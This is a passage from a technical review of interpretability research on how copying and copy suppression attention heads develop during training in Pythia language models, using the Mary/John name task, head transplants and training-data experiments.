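The copying heads help explain why the early models prefer John, but not why the mature models prefer Mary. To study the recovery, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output in turn at each model's last checkpoint and chose the head whose replacement lowered the logit difference most. These heads were L8H9 at 160M, L12H12 at 410M and L11H0 at 1B. The researchers then followed them backward through training.

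### Attention first, then output

In the 160M model, L8H9 changes abruptly between steps 2,000 and 3,000.

| Step | Attention to the second John | Output projection onto John |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.047 | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (floor) | 0.009 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 (mature) | 0.934 | −6.220 |

The sentence about the store has 14 tokens, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give the second "John" about 7 percent. L8H9 gives it less than that at each of the first three checkpoints, and less than 1 percent at its lowest.

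The attention develops before the projection. By step 3,000 the attention has reached 91 percent of its final value, but the projection has reached only 22 percent. Over the next 2,000 steps the attention falls while the projection more than triples, so the extra suppression must come from a change in what the head writes. Dividing the projection by the attention gives a rough estimate of how far the head would lower John's logit at full attention. This estimate is −1.6 at step 3,000, −6.6 at step 5,000 and −6.7 at the end of training.

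L12H12 in the 410M model develops in the same order. Its attention to the second John rises from 0.062 at the floor to 0.722 at step 3,000, then falls to 0.336 by the end of training. Its projection goes from −0.005 to −0.246 and then to −2.105. In both models, the QK circuit seems to attend to John before the OV circuit strongly lowers the John logit. Some of the later growth in the projection's magnitude may only reflect longer unembedding vectors, since their length also affects the projection.

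Dahiya and Blondin measured L11H0 in the 1B model at only two checkpoints, so this order can't be confirmed there. Between the floor and maturity, the head's attention rose from 0.014 to 0.527 and its projection fell from −0.025 to −7.27. It could have developed at any time in the 142,000 steps between those checkpoints.

A delay between attending and suppressing would also fit the 160M model's behaviour on two-token names. At step 3,000, it preferred the correct full name on only 26.7 percent of those prompts, up from 7.5 percent at step 2,000. L8H9 was already attending strongly to John by step 3,000, but on prompts with one-token names, so the comparison is only suggestive.

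### Removing the heads from the mature models

Mean replacement shows how much the mature models depend on these heads.

| | L8H9 (160M) | L12H12 (410M) | L11H0 (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature logit difference | 3.790 | 3.093 | 3.226 |
| After replacing the head | 1.131 | 1.337 | 1.634 |
| Change | −2.66 | −1.76 | −1.59 |
| Accuracy after replacement | 77.7% | 90.0% | 99.3% |

One head therefore accounts for 50 to 70 percent of the logit difference by this measure. The figures are probably a little too high, because Dahiya and Blondin chose each head for having the largest effect.

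Removing L8H9 from the mature 160M model doesn't bring back the early preference for John. The model still favours Mary by 1.131, whereas the floor model favours John by 0.753. Other parts of the model must also have changed in Mary's favour during training, so the growth of this head can't fully explain the recovery.

### Moving the heads into the early models

A parameter transplant reverses the experiment by adding the mature head to the early model. Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's query, key, value and output matrices, along with its own biases, from the mature checkpoint into the same head at the floor. They left every other parameter alone and ran the model normally, so the transplanted head had to work from the early model's residual stream. They expressed the improvement as a share of the distance between the two checkpoints:

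gap closed = (LD with transplant − LD at floor) / (LD at maturity − LD at floor).

At 160M, this is (0.849 + 0.753) / (3.790 + 0.753), or 35.3 percent.

| Model | LD at floor | LD with transplant | Accuracy | Gap closed | Gap closed by eight other heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | −0.753 | +0.849 | 31.7% → 68.7% | 35.3% | −4.7% |
| 410M | −0.702 | +1.876 | 29.3% → 89.3% | 67.9% | 10.7% |
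| 1B | −0.543 | +0.984 | 36.3% → 81.0% | 40.5% | 5.9% |

Transplanting one mature head is enough to make all three models give Mary a higher logit than John on most prompts. This is stronger evidence than the trajectories because it shows that what the head learned changes the early model's behaviour. It also shows that the early residual stream already contains enough information for a suitable head to lower John's logit more than Mary's. A failed transplant would have been hard to interpret, because the early model might have represented names in a form the mature head couldn't use.

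However, the share of the gap that the transplant closes doesn't measure how much of the recovery is due to the head. At 410M, the transplant raises the logit difference by 2.58, but removing the same head from the mature model lowers it by only 1.76. The head may have a larger effect in the early model because other components do some of the same work by the end of training. At 160M, the transplant has the smaller effect, raising the logit difference by 1.60, while removal lowers it by 2.66.

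The last column of the table is a control for whether any mature parameters would help. For each model, Dahiya and Blondin transplanted a random group of eight heads, which helped far less than the single suppressing head. But they excluded from the draw the twenty heads that contribute most directly to the correct name, which are probably the most likely to help. The control shows that mature heads don't generally repair the early model, but some other kind of head might repair it as well as a suppressing head.

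At 410M, adding the eight strongest of those correct-name heads to the transplant raised the gap closed from 67.9 to 88.1 percent and accuracy from 89.3 to 93.3 percent. Both transplants included the suppressing head, so the experiment doesn't show what effect the other eight would have without it.

In a better-matched control, Dahiya and Blondin compared the suppressing head with one other head. They saved the mature suppressing head's output on each prompt and inserted it into the floor model, then did the same with the head whose output was closest in size. The suppressing head's output raised the logit difference by 0.583 at 160M and 0.752 at 410M, while the other head's output changed it by +0.013 and −0.351. The effect therefore comes from what the suppressing head writes, not from the size of the inserted vector.

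These gains are only about a third as large as those from the transplants. A transplanted head computes a new output from the early model's residual stream, where John is ahead, so it may suppress John more. If the output was inserted only at the final position, the transplant could also have helped through changes at earlier positions in the prompt.

### Why scaling up the early head is not enough

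Dahiya and Blondin multiplied L8H9's output at the floor by up to sixteen, and the 160M model stayed below chance throughout. Amplification should have helped if the head had already been doing its mature job, only too weakly to matter.

| Multiplier | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.753 |
| 2 | −0.744 |
| 4 | −0.720 |
| 8 | −0.655 |
| 16 | −0.535 |

Accuracy at the largest multiplier was 36.3 percent. In the 410M model, multiplying by sixteen gave a logit difference of −0.590 and an accuracy of 32.7 percent.

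Scaling fails because a head's output is a sum over all the positions it attends to, and scaling multiplies every term. If a head gives 1 percent of its attention to John and 99 percent to other words, making its output sixteen times stronger amplifies the contributions from John and from the other words equally. Training instead changed the QK circuit, which raised L8H9's attention to the second John from under 1 percent to over 90 percent, and in this sense the mature head computes something new.

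On its own, though, the scaling experiment only weakly supports that conclusion. Multiplying the floor projection of −0.034 by sixteen gives about −0.54, less than a tenth of the mature value, which would take a factor of about 180 to match. The logit difference also improved at every step without levelling off, and at that rate it would cross zero at a factor of about 50. This extrapolation isn't reliable, because such a large output would disturb the final normalisation and the later layers, but a factor of sixteen was too small to rule out a faint version of the mature head.

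The attention measurements are stronger evidence. Transplanting only the query and key parameters, or only the value and output parameters, would show how much of the improvement depends on where the head attends and how much on what it writes.

### Step 1,800 and step 6,000

L8H9's trajectory is descriptive, while the evidence for harmful copying comes from interventions, so the dates they give aren't comparable. Dahiya and Blondin therefore also tested copying and suppression with the same intervention, on closely spaced checkpoints of the retrained 160M model. They compared the 12 copying heads they had selected at the floor with 15 suppressing heads selected at maturity by the same criteria that gave 14 in the released model.

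At each checkpoint, a whole group's output at the final position was replaced with its output on a prompt with a different name at the first mention but still John at the second. A rise in the three-name margin meant that the group had been hurting the model, and a fall meant that it had been helping.

The copying group was reliably harmful at step 1,800, the earliest checkpoint compared, so harmful copying may have begun well before then. (“Reliably” means that the 95 percent interval excluded zero.) The suppressing group first became reliably helpful at step 6,000, though it may have started to help earlier by too little to detect. The released 160M model shows the same order.

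L8H9 already attends to John at step 3,000, which is consistent with the date of step 6,000 because the two dates describe different things.

| | L8H9 | Suppressing group |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Released 160M | Retrained 160M |
| Heads | 1 | 15 |
| Lowest accuracy | Step 2,000 | Step 2,850 |
| Evidence | Attention and output projection | Effect on the three-name margin |
| First clear sign | Step 3,000 | Step 6,000 |

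The retrained model reached its lowest accuracy later, which may explain some of the difference, but the kind of evidence probably explains more. At step 3,000, L8H9 had only 22 percent of its mature projection, and heads at that stage might not yet have a detectable causal effect.

The intervention also misses some suppression. The replacement prompt still has John at the second mention, so a head that lowers whichever name appears there would write nearly the same thing on both prompts. For example, if a head lowered John's logit by 3 when his name is repeated and by 2.5 when it is not, replacing its output would change the logit by only 0.5. Suppression that depends on the first mention had therefore become detectable by step 6,000, but L8H9 could have been lowering John's logit for some time before that. Applying the same intervention to L8H9 alone, at each released checkpoint from step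 2,000 to step 6,000, would give a direct comparison.

In both models, copying becomes harmful before the suppressing head engages, but the results don't establish a particular delay. In the released model, copying is harmful at step 2,000, when L8H9 is still nearly inert, and the head is engaged 1,000 steps later. In the retrained model, the head engages 4,200 steps after copying becomes harmful.

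### An earlier suppressor that faded

Dahiya and Blondin's selection method favours this order. They chose copying heads that did harm at the floor and suppressing heads that helped at the end of training, so the copying heads would tend to look early and the suppressing heads late. Neither group would include a head that suppressed John at step 1,000 and later took on another role. This is a realistic possibility, since Tigges and colleagues found heads changing roles in the 160M model.

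A strong early suppressor is unlikely, though. If another head had been strongly lowering John's logit at the 160M floor, replacing the copying heads' outputs there should have left Mary well ahead. The replacement only roughly cancelled the preference for John. At 410M and 1B, the same replacement left John ahead.

This argument has a gap for copy suppression. Replacing the copying heads would leave a copy suppression head with less to suppress, which could hide it. There is also some evidence that the 160M model was already benefiting from the repetition at the floor, since accuracy fell when Dahiya and Blondin removed the direction that marks John as a repeat. A weak suppressor may have produced this benefit.

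The objection therefore narrows the result but doesn't overturn it. The suppression that the mature models depend on developed after copying had become harmful, but some weaker suppression may have come earlier and faded. Much of the data needed to check this probably already exists, because Dahiya and Blondin replaced every head individually in their search for copying heads. The heads whose replacement hurt performance are the candidates for early suppressors, and tracking them through the rest of training would show whether any faded.

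### Whether L8H9 is a copy suppression head

Dahiya and Blondin call L8H9 a suppressing head, and its attention and output support that description. They did not test whether weakening the earlier prediction of "John" reduces the head's attention. McDougall and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-2 Small.

The main evidence that L8H9 is a copy suppression head is that Tigges and colleagues independently labeled it as one. However, the CSPA threshold was only 10 percent, so copy suppression could leave most of the head's effect unexplained. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) also lists L8H9 as a copy suppression head, but its labels come from the earlier circuit analysis, so it doesn't provide a second confirmation.

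Experiments on the head's inputs fit more than one explanation. Replacing the first feed-forward block's output cut L8H9's attention to the second John by about a quarter and roughly halved the attention from L12H12 and L11H0. Dahiya and Blondin then isolated the direct connection from that block to each suppressing head and found that it carried none of the effect on attention. The information must therefore pass through components in between. Those components might raise John's logit, which L8H9 would then lower, or they might only mark John as a repeated name.

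At the 1B floor, John's median rank among possible next tokens is 57, so the model is far from confidently predicting it. Transplanting the mature L11H0 into that model still improves its logit difference by 1.53. The head therefore seems to work without a confident prediction, unless John ranks much higher partway through the network than at the output. John may still rank above most other words in the prompt, which would be enough for the relative cut-off in the CSPA score. At the 160M floor, John's median rank is 7, so the result for L8H9 fits copy suppression whether the standard is a confident prediction or a high rank relative to other words in the prompt.

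L8H9 might also work partly by steering other heads. *Detection Without Suppression*, the earlier workshop version of Dahiya and Blondin's paper, attributed the recovery to S-inhibition heads, which direct the name movers away from John. It reported that these heads eventually contribute 10.8 times as much to the logit difference as the name movers, but have no large measurable effect during the dip. The two versions could be describing some of the same heads under different names, since S-inhibition heads attend from the final position to the second John, as L8H9 does. A classification based on attention alone would therefore count L8H9 as an S-inhibition head.

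L8H9's projection of −6.22 shows that it also lowers John's logit directly, which an S-inhibition head need not do. It could still affect L9H4 and L10H7, two name movers in later layers, and mean replacement would measure the direct and indirect effects together. The circuit studies don't suggest that the indirect effect is a large part of its role. L8H9 was not among the three S-inhibition heads that Tigges and colleagues found in the 160M model, nor was it the one that *Talking Heads* found evidence for.

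L8H9 is clearly a suppression head, and copy suppression is a plausible but untested explanation for why it suppresses John. The transplanted 160M model would be a good place to test this. Twelve of the 21 copying heads that Dahiya and Blondin selected there are in layers before L8H9 and can affect what it reads. If replacing those 12 heads' outputs made the transplanted L8H9 attend much less to John, that would suggest it responds to the promotion of his name. If its attention barely changed, it would more likely be responding to the repetition itself.

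## Why suppression might develop after copying

Dahiya and Blondin found that, in the three Pythia models they studied most closely, copying did harm while the head that later corrects it was still nearly inactive. They leave the cause open, but suggest that suppression may be useless until something predicts the repeated name, or that the order in which copying and suppression develop may come from the training text. These explanations are hard to tell apart because most ways of changing how a model learns to copy also change what suppression has to correct.

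### The dependency argument

A copy suppression head lowers the probability of tokens that earlier layers already predict. Early in training, the model gives a repeated token little probability until copying heads raise it. Training strengthens a head only if its output lowers the loss. If these premises hold, a copy suppression head can't lower the loss until copying is under way, so it must develop later.

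The loss function makes the last premise precise. For a single prediction, the loss L changes with the logit z(t) of a token t at the rate

∂L/∂z(t) = p(t) − y(t),

where p(t) is the probability the model gives to t, and y(t) is 1 if t is the next token and 0 otherwise. When t is wrong, the incentive to lower its logit therefore equals its probability. An untrained model with 50,000 tokens gives each one a probability of about 0.00002, and lowering a wrong token's logit by 1 reduces the loss by about 0.00001. If copying has raised that token to 20 percent, the same change reduces the loss by about 0.135, more than 10,000 times as much. This applies to every suppression head, including one that lowers repeated words without checking whether the model predicts them.

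The premise about copying heads is the weakest, because a model can also predict a repeated token for other reasons. After "New York" and then a second "New", it may predict "York" because the two words often appear together. The formula shows that suppressing a token helps only if some part of the model already predicts it, but that part need not be a copying head.

### The data argument

The other explanation is based on how often each pattern occurs. Words that have appeared in a text tend to appear again, so copying helps in many places. Contexts where repeating a word is predictably wrong are rarer. Models tend to learn patterns that affect many tokens before patterns that affect few, so they learn these exceptions later. Frequency also affects whether a model learns to copy at all. Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads generally did not form when pairs of tokens repeated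 too rarely or too unreliably in the training data.

Copying can help even when it is usually wrong. If a copied token is correct 10 percent of the time, raising its logit lowers the loss, because an untrained model gives it a probability of only 0.002 percent.

Once the model's probability for copied tokens matches how often they are correct, lowering it for all of them no longer helps. Suppression then helps only if the head can identify contexts where copying fails, such as a sentence in which John is already the one giving the drink. According to the data argument, these heads develop late because such contexts are scarce.

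The explanations make different predictions about changes to training.

| Change | Dependency argument | Data argument |
|---|---|---|
| Delay copying, same text | Suppression is delayed too | Suppression develops at the usual time |
| Remove copying, same text | Suppression develops only for tokens the model predicts for other reasons | Suppression still develops |
| Make the exceptions more common | Suppression still follows copying | Suppression develops earlier, perhaps before copying |

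Both could be true. The training text could determine how soon suppression becomes worth learning, while copying remains a precondition for it.

### Adding the exceptions to ordinary text

Dahiya and Blondin varied the frequency of the exceptions directly. They trained eight-layer models for 40,000 steps on Wikipedia text, replacing 0, 5, 15 or 30 percent of the sequences with Mary and John sentences. In the main comparison, the four models started from the same parameters and drew on the same stream of ordinary text. They tested each model on 300 prompts with names from the added sentences and 300 with new names, all using sentence frames from training.

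| Task sentences | Lowest accuracy, new names | Final accuracy, new names | Final accuracy, familiar names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Stays below chance | 28.3% | 21.7% |
| 5% | 45.7% | 90.3% | 100% |
| 15% | 46.7% | 91.0% | 100% |
| 30% | No dip | 75.7% | 100% |

The pattern fits the data argument. The model ended up favoring the repeated name when trained without task sentences, and the dip disappeared when there were enough of them. Two more training seeds at each rate gave the same qualitative result.

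However, the dips at 5 and 15 percent are shallow. With 300 prompts, the margin of error around 50 percent is nearly 6 points, so neither dip is clearly below chance on its own. The main evidence for the dips is that they recurred in all three seeds.

The lower final accuracy at 30 percent probably has a separate cause. The added sentences came from a pool of 4,000, so each one appeared about 96 times on average over the whole run, compared with 16 times at the 5 percent rate. With that much repetition, the model may have memorized the names in those sentences instead of learning the general rule.

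These results can't show whether suppression needs copying, because Dahiya and Blondin report only accuracy for these models. The model with 30 percent task sentences may have learned to raise Mary's logit without lowering John's. It could also have learned copying and then suppression before the first evaluation.

The run without task sentences is also too short to show that a model never learns the correction from ordinary text. It used 32 sequences of 256 tokens per step, or about 330 million tokens in total, which is less than a sixth of what Pythia is trained on by step 1,000.

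### A symbolic task with a common rule and a rare exception

In a simpler experiment without language, Dahiya and Blondin trained two-layer transformers on sequences of three symbols. In 90 to 98 percent of the sequences, the symbols were all different and the correct answer was the last one (the copying rule). In the rest, the first symbol appeared again in third place, as in "a b a", and the correct answer was the middle symbol, b.

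All ten runs dipped below chance on the exceptions. Dipping below chance is a weak criterion, because with 50 or 100 symbols to choose from, chance was only 1 or 2 percent. A model that always copies the last symbol gets every exception wrong, so it falls below chance as soon as it learns the common rule.

The intervention result is more informative. The researchers replaced the repeated symbol in third place with a random one and measured the change in the logit of b minus the logit of a. In nine of the ten runs, the replacement helped at one checkpoint and hurt at the next, by more than 0.1 in both cases. The model had therefore begun to use the repetition to find the right answer. Eight runs varied the model and training settings, and two repeated the strongest configuration with new seeds, so the ten runs aren't all independent designs.

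The experiment shows that a common copying rule and a rarer exception are enough to produce the dip and the reversal, but not that rarity is the cause. The exception is also harder to learn, since the model must compare the first and third symbols, whereas copying requires only the third. Runs in which half of the examples were exceptions would help to separate rarity from difficulty. If copying still came first in those runs, difficulty would be the better explanation.

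The task also does not show whether suppression depends on copying. "Copying" here means only that the model answers with the last symbol, and the model can solve the exception by raising b without lowering a.

### Ordinary text without a recovery

Dahiya and Blondin also trained two eight-layer models on OpenWebText with no added task sentences. One ran for 200,000 steps and the other for 105,000. Both stayed near 50 percent accuracy on the Mary and John prompts, but for much of training they gave John a slightly higher logit on average.

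| | Longer run | Shorter run |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit difference | −0.260 (step 25,000) | −0.259 (step 40,000) |
| Final logit difference | +0.141 | −0.231 |
| Checkpoints where replacing the state at the second John helped | 64 of 65 | 46 of 46 |

So the harmful phase can arise from ordinary text alone. But the recovery seen in mature Pythia models did not follow, which suggests that harmful sensitivity to repetition isn't enough for a model to develop effective suppression. This is consistent with the dependency argument, which is only that suppression needs copying.

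The models may have been too small. They are close in size to Pythia 70M, which Tigges and colleagues found never learns the Mary and John task. Training a larger model on the same text would show whether size or data prevented the recovery.

### Capitals, years and verbs

The two explanations should apply to other tasks where copying leads to a wrong answer. Dahiya and Blondin's capital-city task states the capitals of two countries, then asks for the capital of the first. Each capital appears once, so the wrong answer is more recent than the right one but no more frequent. An induction head that matches only the last word, "is", would find both capitals.

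Accuracy on this task falls to 8.3 percent at step 3,000 before recovering. The researchers chose a head that lowers the wrong capital's logit in the mature model and tested it at earlier training steps. Replacing the head's output changed the score (the correct capital's logit minus the wrong one's) by −0.029 at step 2,000 and +0.044 at step 3,000. In the mature model, replacing it lowered the score by 1.330, from 1.970 to 0.640.

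The suppressing head therefore has almost no effect during the dip and a large effect later, as on the Mary and John task. In both cases, choosing the head at the end of training favours heads that develop late. The researchers also did not test whether copying caused the dip.

In one prompt from the Greater-Than task, a war lasts from 1723 "to the year 17", and the model should complete the date with a number above 23. The score is the total probability the model gives to numbers above 23 minus the total for 23 and below. Copying "23" lowers the score, so copying early in training could plausibly explain a low score.

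Replacing the state at "23" with the state from a prompt with a different starting year raised the score at step 1,000 by 0.082 at 160M, 0.097 at 410M and 0.319 at 1B. In the mature models, the same replacement lowered the score by 0.667 to 0.737. The model's use of the starting year therefore changes from harmful to helpful during training at all three sizes. Dahiya and Blondin did not identify a suppression head here, and a mature model could succeed by raising later years rather than by suppression.

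Subject-verb agreement shows no such reversal. The prompts place a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The keys near the cabinet". Replacing the state at the distracting noun improved the score by 0.020 at step 256 and 0.022 at maturity, and the effect was positive at every checkpoint tested. This result doesn't favour either explanation, because the wrong verb form isn't in the prompt for the model to copy, so neither predicts a reversal.

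### Avoiding repeats without induction heads

Toy models show that a transformer can learn to avoid immediate repetition without an induction head. In one experiment, each training sequence repeated a random block of six letters four times ("ABCDEFABCDEF..."). A one-layer attention-only transformer can't form an ordinary induction head, but it still learned not to predict the current letter as the next one. It did this through the direct path from the embedding to the unembedding, which bypasses attention.

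In another version, the experimenter changed the architecture so that each key also carried information about the previous letter, which makes induction possible in one layer. Two heads then copied the letter from five places back, which is the correct next letter in a repeating block of six. The other two attended to the last few letters and lowered those letters' logits. Because all four heads were in the same layer, these two could not use the copying heads' output, so they are suppression heads in the broad sense but not copy suppression heads.

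This fits both the loss formula and the data argument. With 26 letters, an untrained model already gives each wrong letter a probability of about 4 percent, which suppression can lower before any head copies. Letters also rarely follow themselves in these sequences, so avoiding an immediate repeat is usually correct. The models did much worse on the rare blocks that contain such repeats, such as "AABBCC".

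The experiment rules out the claim that suppression always needs induction heads. It doesn't show that suppression came first, because the analysis covers only trained models and the one-layer model's heads also copied recent letters. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, lowering the probability of individual tokens is much less useful as a first step.

### The Hapax models

A better test would discourage copying in a realistic language model, as Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) did in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained 1B-parameter models on the Pile with Pythia's settings for 19,900 steps. Their method, Hapax, still gave the model all the text but left out of the loss every token that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the same sequence. For example, if "New York" appeared twice, the second "York" would not count. This removed 31.7 percent of the tokens from the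 loss.

At step 5,000, Hapax correctly continued repeated random sequences 13.3 percent of the time, compared with 93.7 percent for the ordinary model. A control model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, scored 93.5 percent, so training on fewer tokens alone does not explain the drop. At some point during training, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads gave more than 80 percent of their attention to the token an induction head would copy, but only one Hapax head did.

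No published study appears to have tested these models for copy suppression with a CSPA score or the Mary and John task. The closest evidence comes from Şahin and colleagues' own experiment on repeated random sequences. In each model, they took the ten heads that attended most to the token an induction head would copy and replaced each head's output with its average. Six of the ten Hapax heads had been lowering that token's probability, compared with two of the ten in the ordinary model.

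These models are useful because the two explanations predict opposite results for them. Hapax weakens copying, so the dependency argument predicts less suppression. But Hapax also changes which examples count toward the loss. When "New" appears again after an earlier "New York", the loss excludes the next token if it is "York" but includes it if it is "Jersey". In the remaining examples, the token an induction head would copy is therefore always wrong, so the data argument predicts more suppression, and possibly earlier suppression.

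The six heads are only tentative evidence for the data argument. The ordinary model has many strong induction heads, which could fill most of its top ten and leave its suppression heads out of the comparison. Hapax also retained some copying, and on ordinary text it may still have predicted words such as "York" from common word pairs, which suppression heads could then lower. The result is stronger evidence against the idea that suppression needs strong induction heads than against the general claim that it needs a prediction to act on.

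Hapax also still counts most name copying towards the loss. In the Mary and John prompt, "to John" has not appeared before, so the final "John" in a similar training sentence would still count. The Hapax model could well develop the same name-copying heads as Pythia. An experimenter should therefore measure name suppression separately from suppression on repeated random sequences.

Şahin and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, so their models could also be used to time changes much more precisely than the released Pythia models. A direct test would score all 128 heads at each checkpoint in both the ordinary and Hapax models. If suppression appeared in Hapax before any substantial copying, the dependency argument would hold only if something other than copying produced the predictions that those heads lower.

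### Other ways to weaken copying

Other methods could change copying without masking the loss. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, gave some training tokens more weight than others and could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of the induction circuit in a model with 3 million parameters. But reweighting may also change how much the model learns from the exceptions, so either explanation could account for a later change in suppression.

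That model is also too shallow to test copy suppression of induction, because its induction heads are in the second of two layers and no later head can read their predictions. *Structural Inference* (2025) reports that, in a small language model, the heads outside the induction circuit tend to "suppress" induction patterns. But this finding describes how the loss responds when a head's parameters vary, and does not show that those heads lower the copied token's logit.

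The models in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) have a separate component for explicit copying. At 1.7B parameters, the rest of the model developed 4 induction heads by one measure, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. If the copying component contributes only at the output, the attention heads don't have access to its predictions, but they can still lower the loss by correcting its mistakes. Finding suppression heads in such a model would show that they can form without this access, as long as suppression lowers the loss. Finding few would suggest that they need access to the copied prediction.

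### Overconfidence and other reasons to suppress

Neither explanation establishes what a model gains by keeping heads that lower its own predictions. McDougall and colleagues offer three speculative theories for why such heads form.

One possible explanation is that copy suppression heads reduce overconfidence. If a model raises a token's probability from 95 to 99 percent, the loss falls by only 0.04 if the token is correct. If it is wrong and the other probabilities shrink in proportion, the loss rises by 1.61. A head that prevents such extreme probabilities could therefore be useful even if the model is usually right.

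L10H7's effect on GPT-2 Small fits this theory. McDougall and colleagues compared the model's stated probabilities with how often its predictions were correct, and L10H7 reduced overconfidence more than any other head. It also spread probability over more tokens. (The paper also states that removing L10H7's direct effect makes the model underconfident. This contradicts its other results, since removing a head that reduces overconfidence should increase it.)

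They suggest checking whether the tokens a head suppresses as it forms already have very high probabilities. On the Mary and John task in Pythia 160M, John's average probability is only 2.4 percent at step 2,000, shortly before L8H9 engages. That head is therefore unlikely to have formed because the model was extremely confident in John, although it could have been correcting confident predictions in other text.

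Another theory is that early heads learn that a word is more likely once it has appeared, and suppression heads then correct the cases where the early heads copy too readily. This predicts that suppression begins at about the same time as copying or soon after, which fits the Pythia evidence. This theory overlaps with the overconfidence theory, because lowering the probability of copied tokens reduces the loss whenever their average probability is higher than the share of the time they are right, even if that probability is low.

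The remaining theory applies to models that use the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. In these models, the direct path from input to output tends to predict the current token again, and suppression heads might cancel that prediction. If so, they could form before any copying head. But McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in Pythia, which uses separate matrices, although it was weaker there. Shared matrices might make suppression stronger, but they can't be the only reason it develops.

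The fully trained GPT-2 Small is little help in choosing between these theories. L10H7 barely suppresses function words such as "of" and "the", but all three theories predict this. The naive-copying theory predicts it because one occurrence of "the" is weak evidence that it will appear again. The other two predict it because function words have shorter unembedding vectors, so the model may predict them less confidently and the direct path may repeat them less.

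McDougall and colleagues also caution that a head may form for one reason and later become useful for another. For instance, L10H7's suppression of related words may have developed after the head formed. Measuring how L8H9 affects overconfidence in ordinary text at training steps between 2,000 and 5,000 would give better evidence about why the head formed than any measurement on the finished model.

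## Whether suppression recurs across model sizes

Much of the detailed evidence comes from Pythia 160M, the second-smallest model in the original suite. Suppression could recur in larger models in four senses, and researchers have tested each on a different range of models.

| What might recur | What would show it | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model favours John early in training and Mary later, and both preferences depend on the second John | Pythia 70M to 12B, some only in part |
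| Role | A head lowers the logit of a name it attends to, and this affects performance on the task | Pythia 160M to 2.8B |
| Position | The suppression head is about the same share of the way through the network | Pythia 160M, 410M and 1B |
| Mechanism | The head's QK and OV circuits work like those of L10H7 in GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium, QK circuit only |

Evidence that suppression recurs in one sense doesn't establish that it recurs in the others. A model could switch its prediction from John to Mary without any suppression head if its S-inhibition heads steered the name movers well enough. Two heads could also play the same role by different mechanisms, for instance if one attends to John because the model predicts that name and the other because the name is repeated.

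### The early preference from 70M to 12B

Dahiya and Blondin tested for harmful early use of the second John at all eight sizes, but with three different interventions. From 70M to 1.4B, they replaced the output of the first feed-forward block with its output on a prompt where no name repeats. At 2.8B, they replaced the second John in the prompt with a third name. At 6.9B and 12B, they replaced the residual stream at the second John, in roughly the second quarter of the layers, with its state from a matched prompt.

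| Model | Intervention | LD at the floor | Change at the floor | Change at maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | First feed-forward block | −2.327 | +1.808 | Not reported |
| 160M | First feed-forward block | −0.757 | +0.769 | Not reported |
| 410M | First feed-forward block | −0.616 | +0.149 | Not reported |
| 1B | First feed-forward block | −0.651 | +0.493 | Not reported |
| 1.4B | First feed-forward block | −0.517 | +0.371 | Not reported |
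| 2.8B | Edit to the text | −0.504 | +0.456 | −4.076 |
| 6.9B | State at the second John | Not reported | +0.837 | −4.118 |
| 12B | State at the second John | Not reported | +0.434 | −3.955 |

The intervention helped the early model at every size, and the 95 percent intervals for the five smallest models all exclude zero. The sizes of the changes are comparable only within one type of intervention. Among the five smallest models, replacing the block's output cancelled the whole preference for John at 160M and between 70 and 80 percent of it at 70M, 1B and 1.4B. At 410M it cancelled only 24 percent, so most of that model's preference seems not to depend on this block. The table shows no steady trend with size.

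The result also depends on which outputs are used as replacements. In a separate experiment at 2.8B, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the outputs of the early feed-forward blocks. Using outputs from prompts without a repeated name raised accuracy from 29.7 to 60.3 percent, but using average outputs raised it only to 46.7 percent, still below chance.

The best comparison across sizes is between 160M, 6.9B and 12B, because all three models had the same kind of swap at the second John. At 160M, the swap changed the logit difference by +0.953 at the floor and −4.123 at maturity. The mature effects at 6.9B and 12B are almost the same, although 12B has 75 times as many parameters as 160M. This is good evidence that the reversal at the second John recurs in large Pythia models. The early dip may be shallower at 12B, where accuracy fell to 42.0 percent, than at 6.9B, where it fell to 32.3 percent. But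 the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the true minimum could be lower in either model.

These results don't show that the larger models have suppression heads. Once mature, those models clearly depend on the second John, but S-inhibition heads also attend to that position, so replacing the state there could disrupt either kind of head. The 70M model has the strongest early preference for John in the table, yet Tigges and colleagues found that it never learns the task. Early copying can therefore recur in a model that never develops an effective correction.

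Dahiya and Blondin did not trace a suppression head in any model above 1B parameters. They describe the wider results as a recurring pattern in training and don't claim that models of every size use the same circuit.

### The same types of head from 160M to 2.8B

Tigges and colleagues provide the broadest evidence about the role of suppression heads, using path patching on models with 160M to 2.8B parameters. They left out the 70M model, which doesn't learn the task, and the 6.9B and 12B models, which would have taken too much computing power to analyze.

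Copy suppression heads and name movers together accounted for more than 70 percent of the direct effect on the logit difference, but this combined figure can't show how much suppression contributes at each size. Tigges and colleagues also state that copy suppression heads are active in every model's circuit. This is better evidence that the role recurs, although a head needed a CSPA score of only 10 percent to count as a copy suppression head.

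It is less clear whether these heads help at every size. The selection rule in the main text keeps a head only if removing it lowers the logit difference, which would leave only helpful heads. But the appendix also counts negative name movers, which make the model less likely to predict Mary. Dahiya and Blondin's results show that the main suppressing head helps at 160M, 410M and 1B, since removing it hurt the mature model and transplanting it improved the early one. For 1.4B and 2.8B, the only evidence for suppression heads is the circuit analysis.

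The rest of the circuit is similar across sizes, except that the 160M model has no duplicate-token heads. In the larger models, these heads help signal that John has appeared before, while the 160M model relies on its induction heads for that. This difference probably matters little for suppression, because Tigges and colleagues found that copy suppression heads don't use the S-inhibition heads' output. They also caution that harder tasks, which small models can't do, might allow a wider range of solutions and show less similarity across sizes.

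### Whether larger models spread the work over more heads

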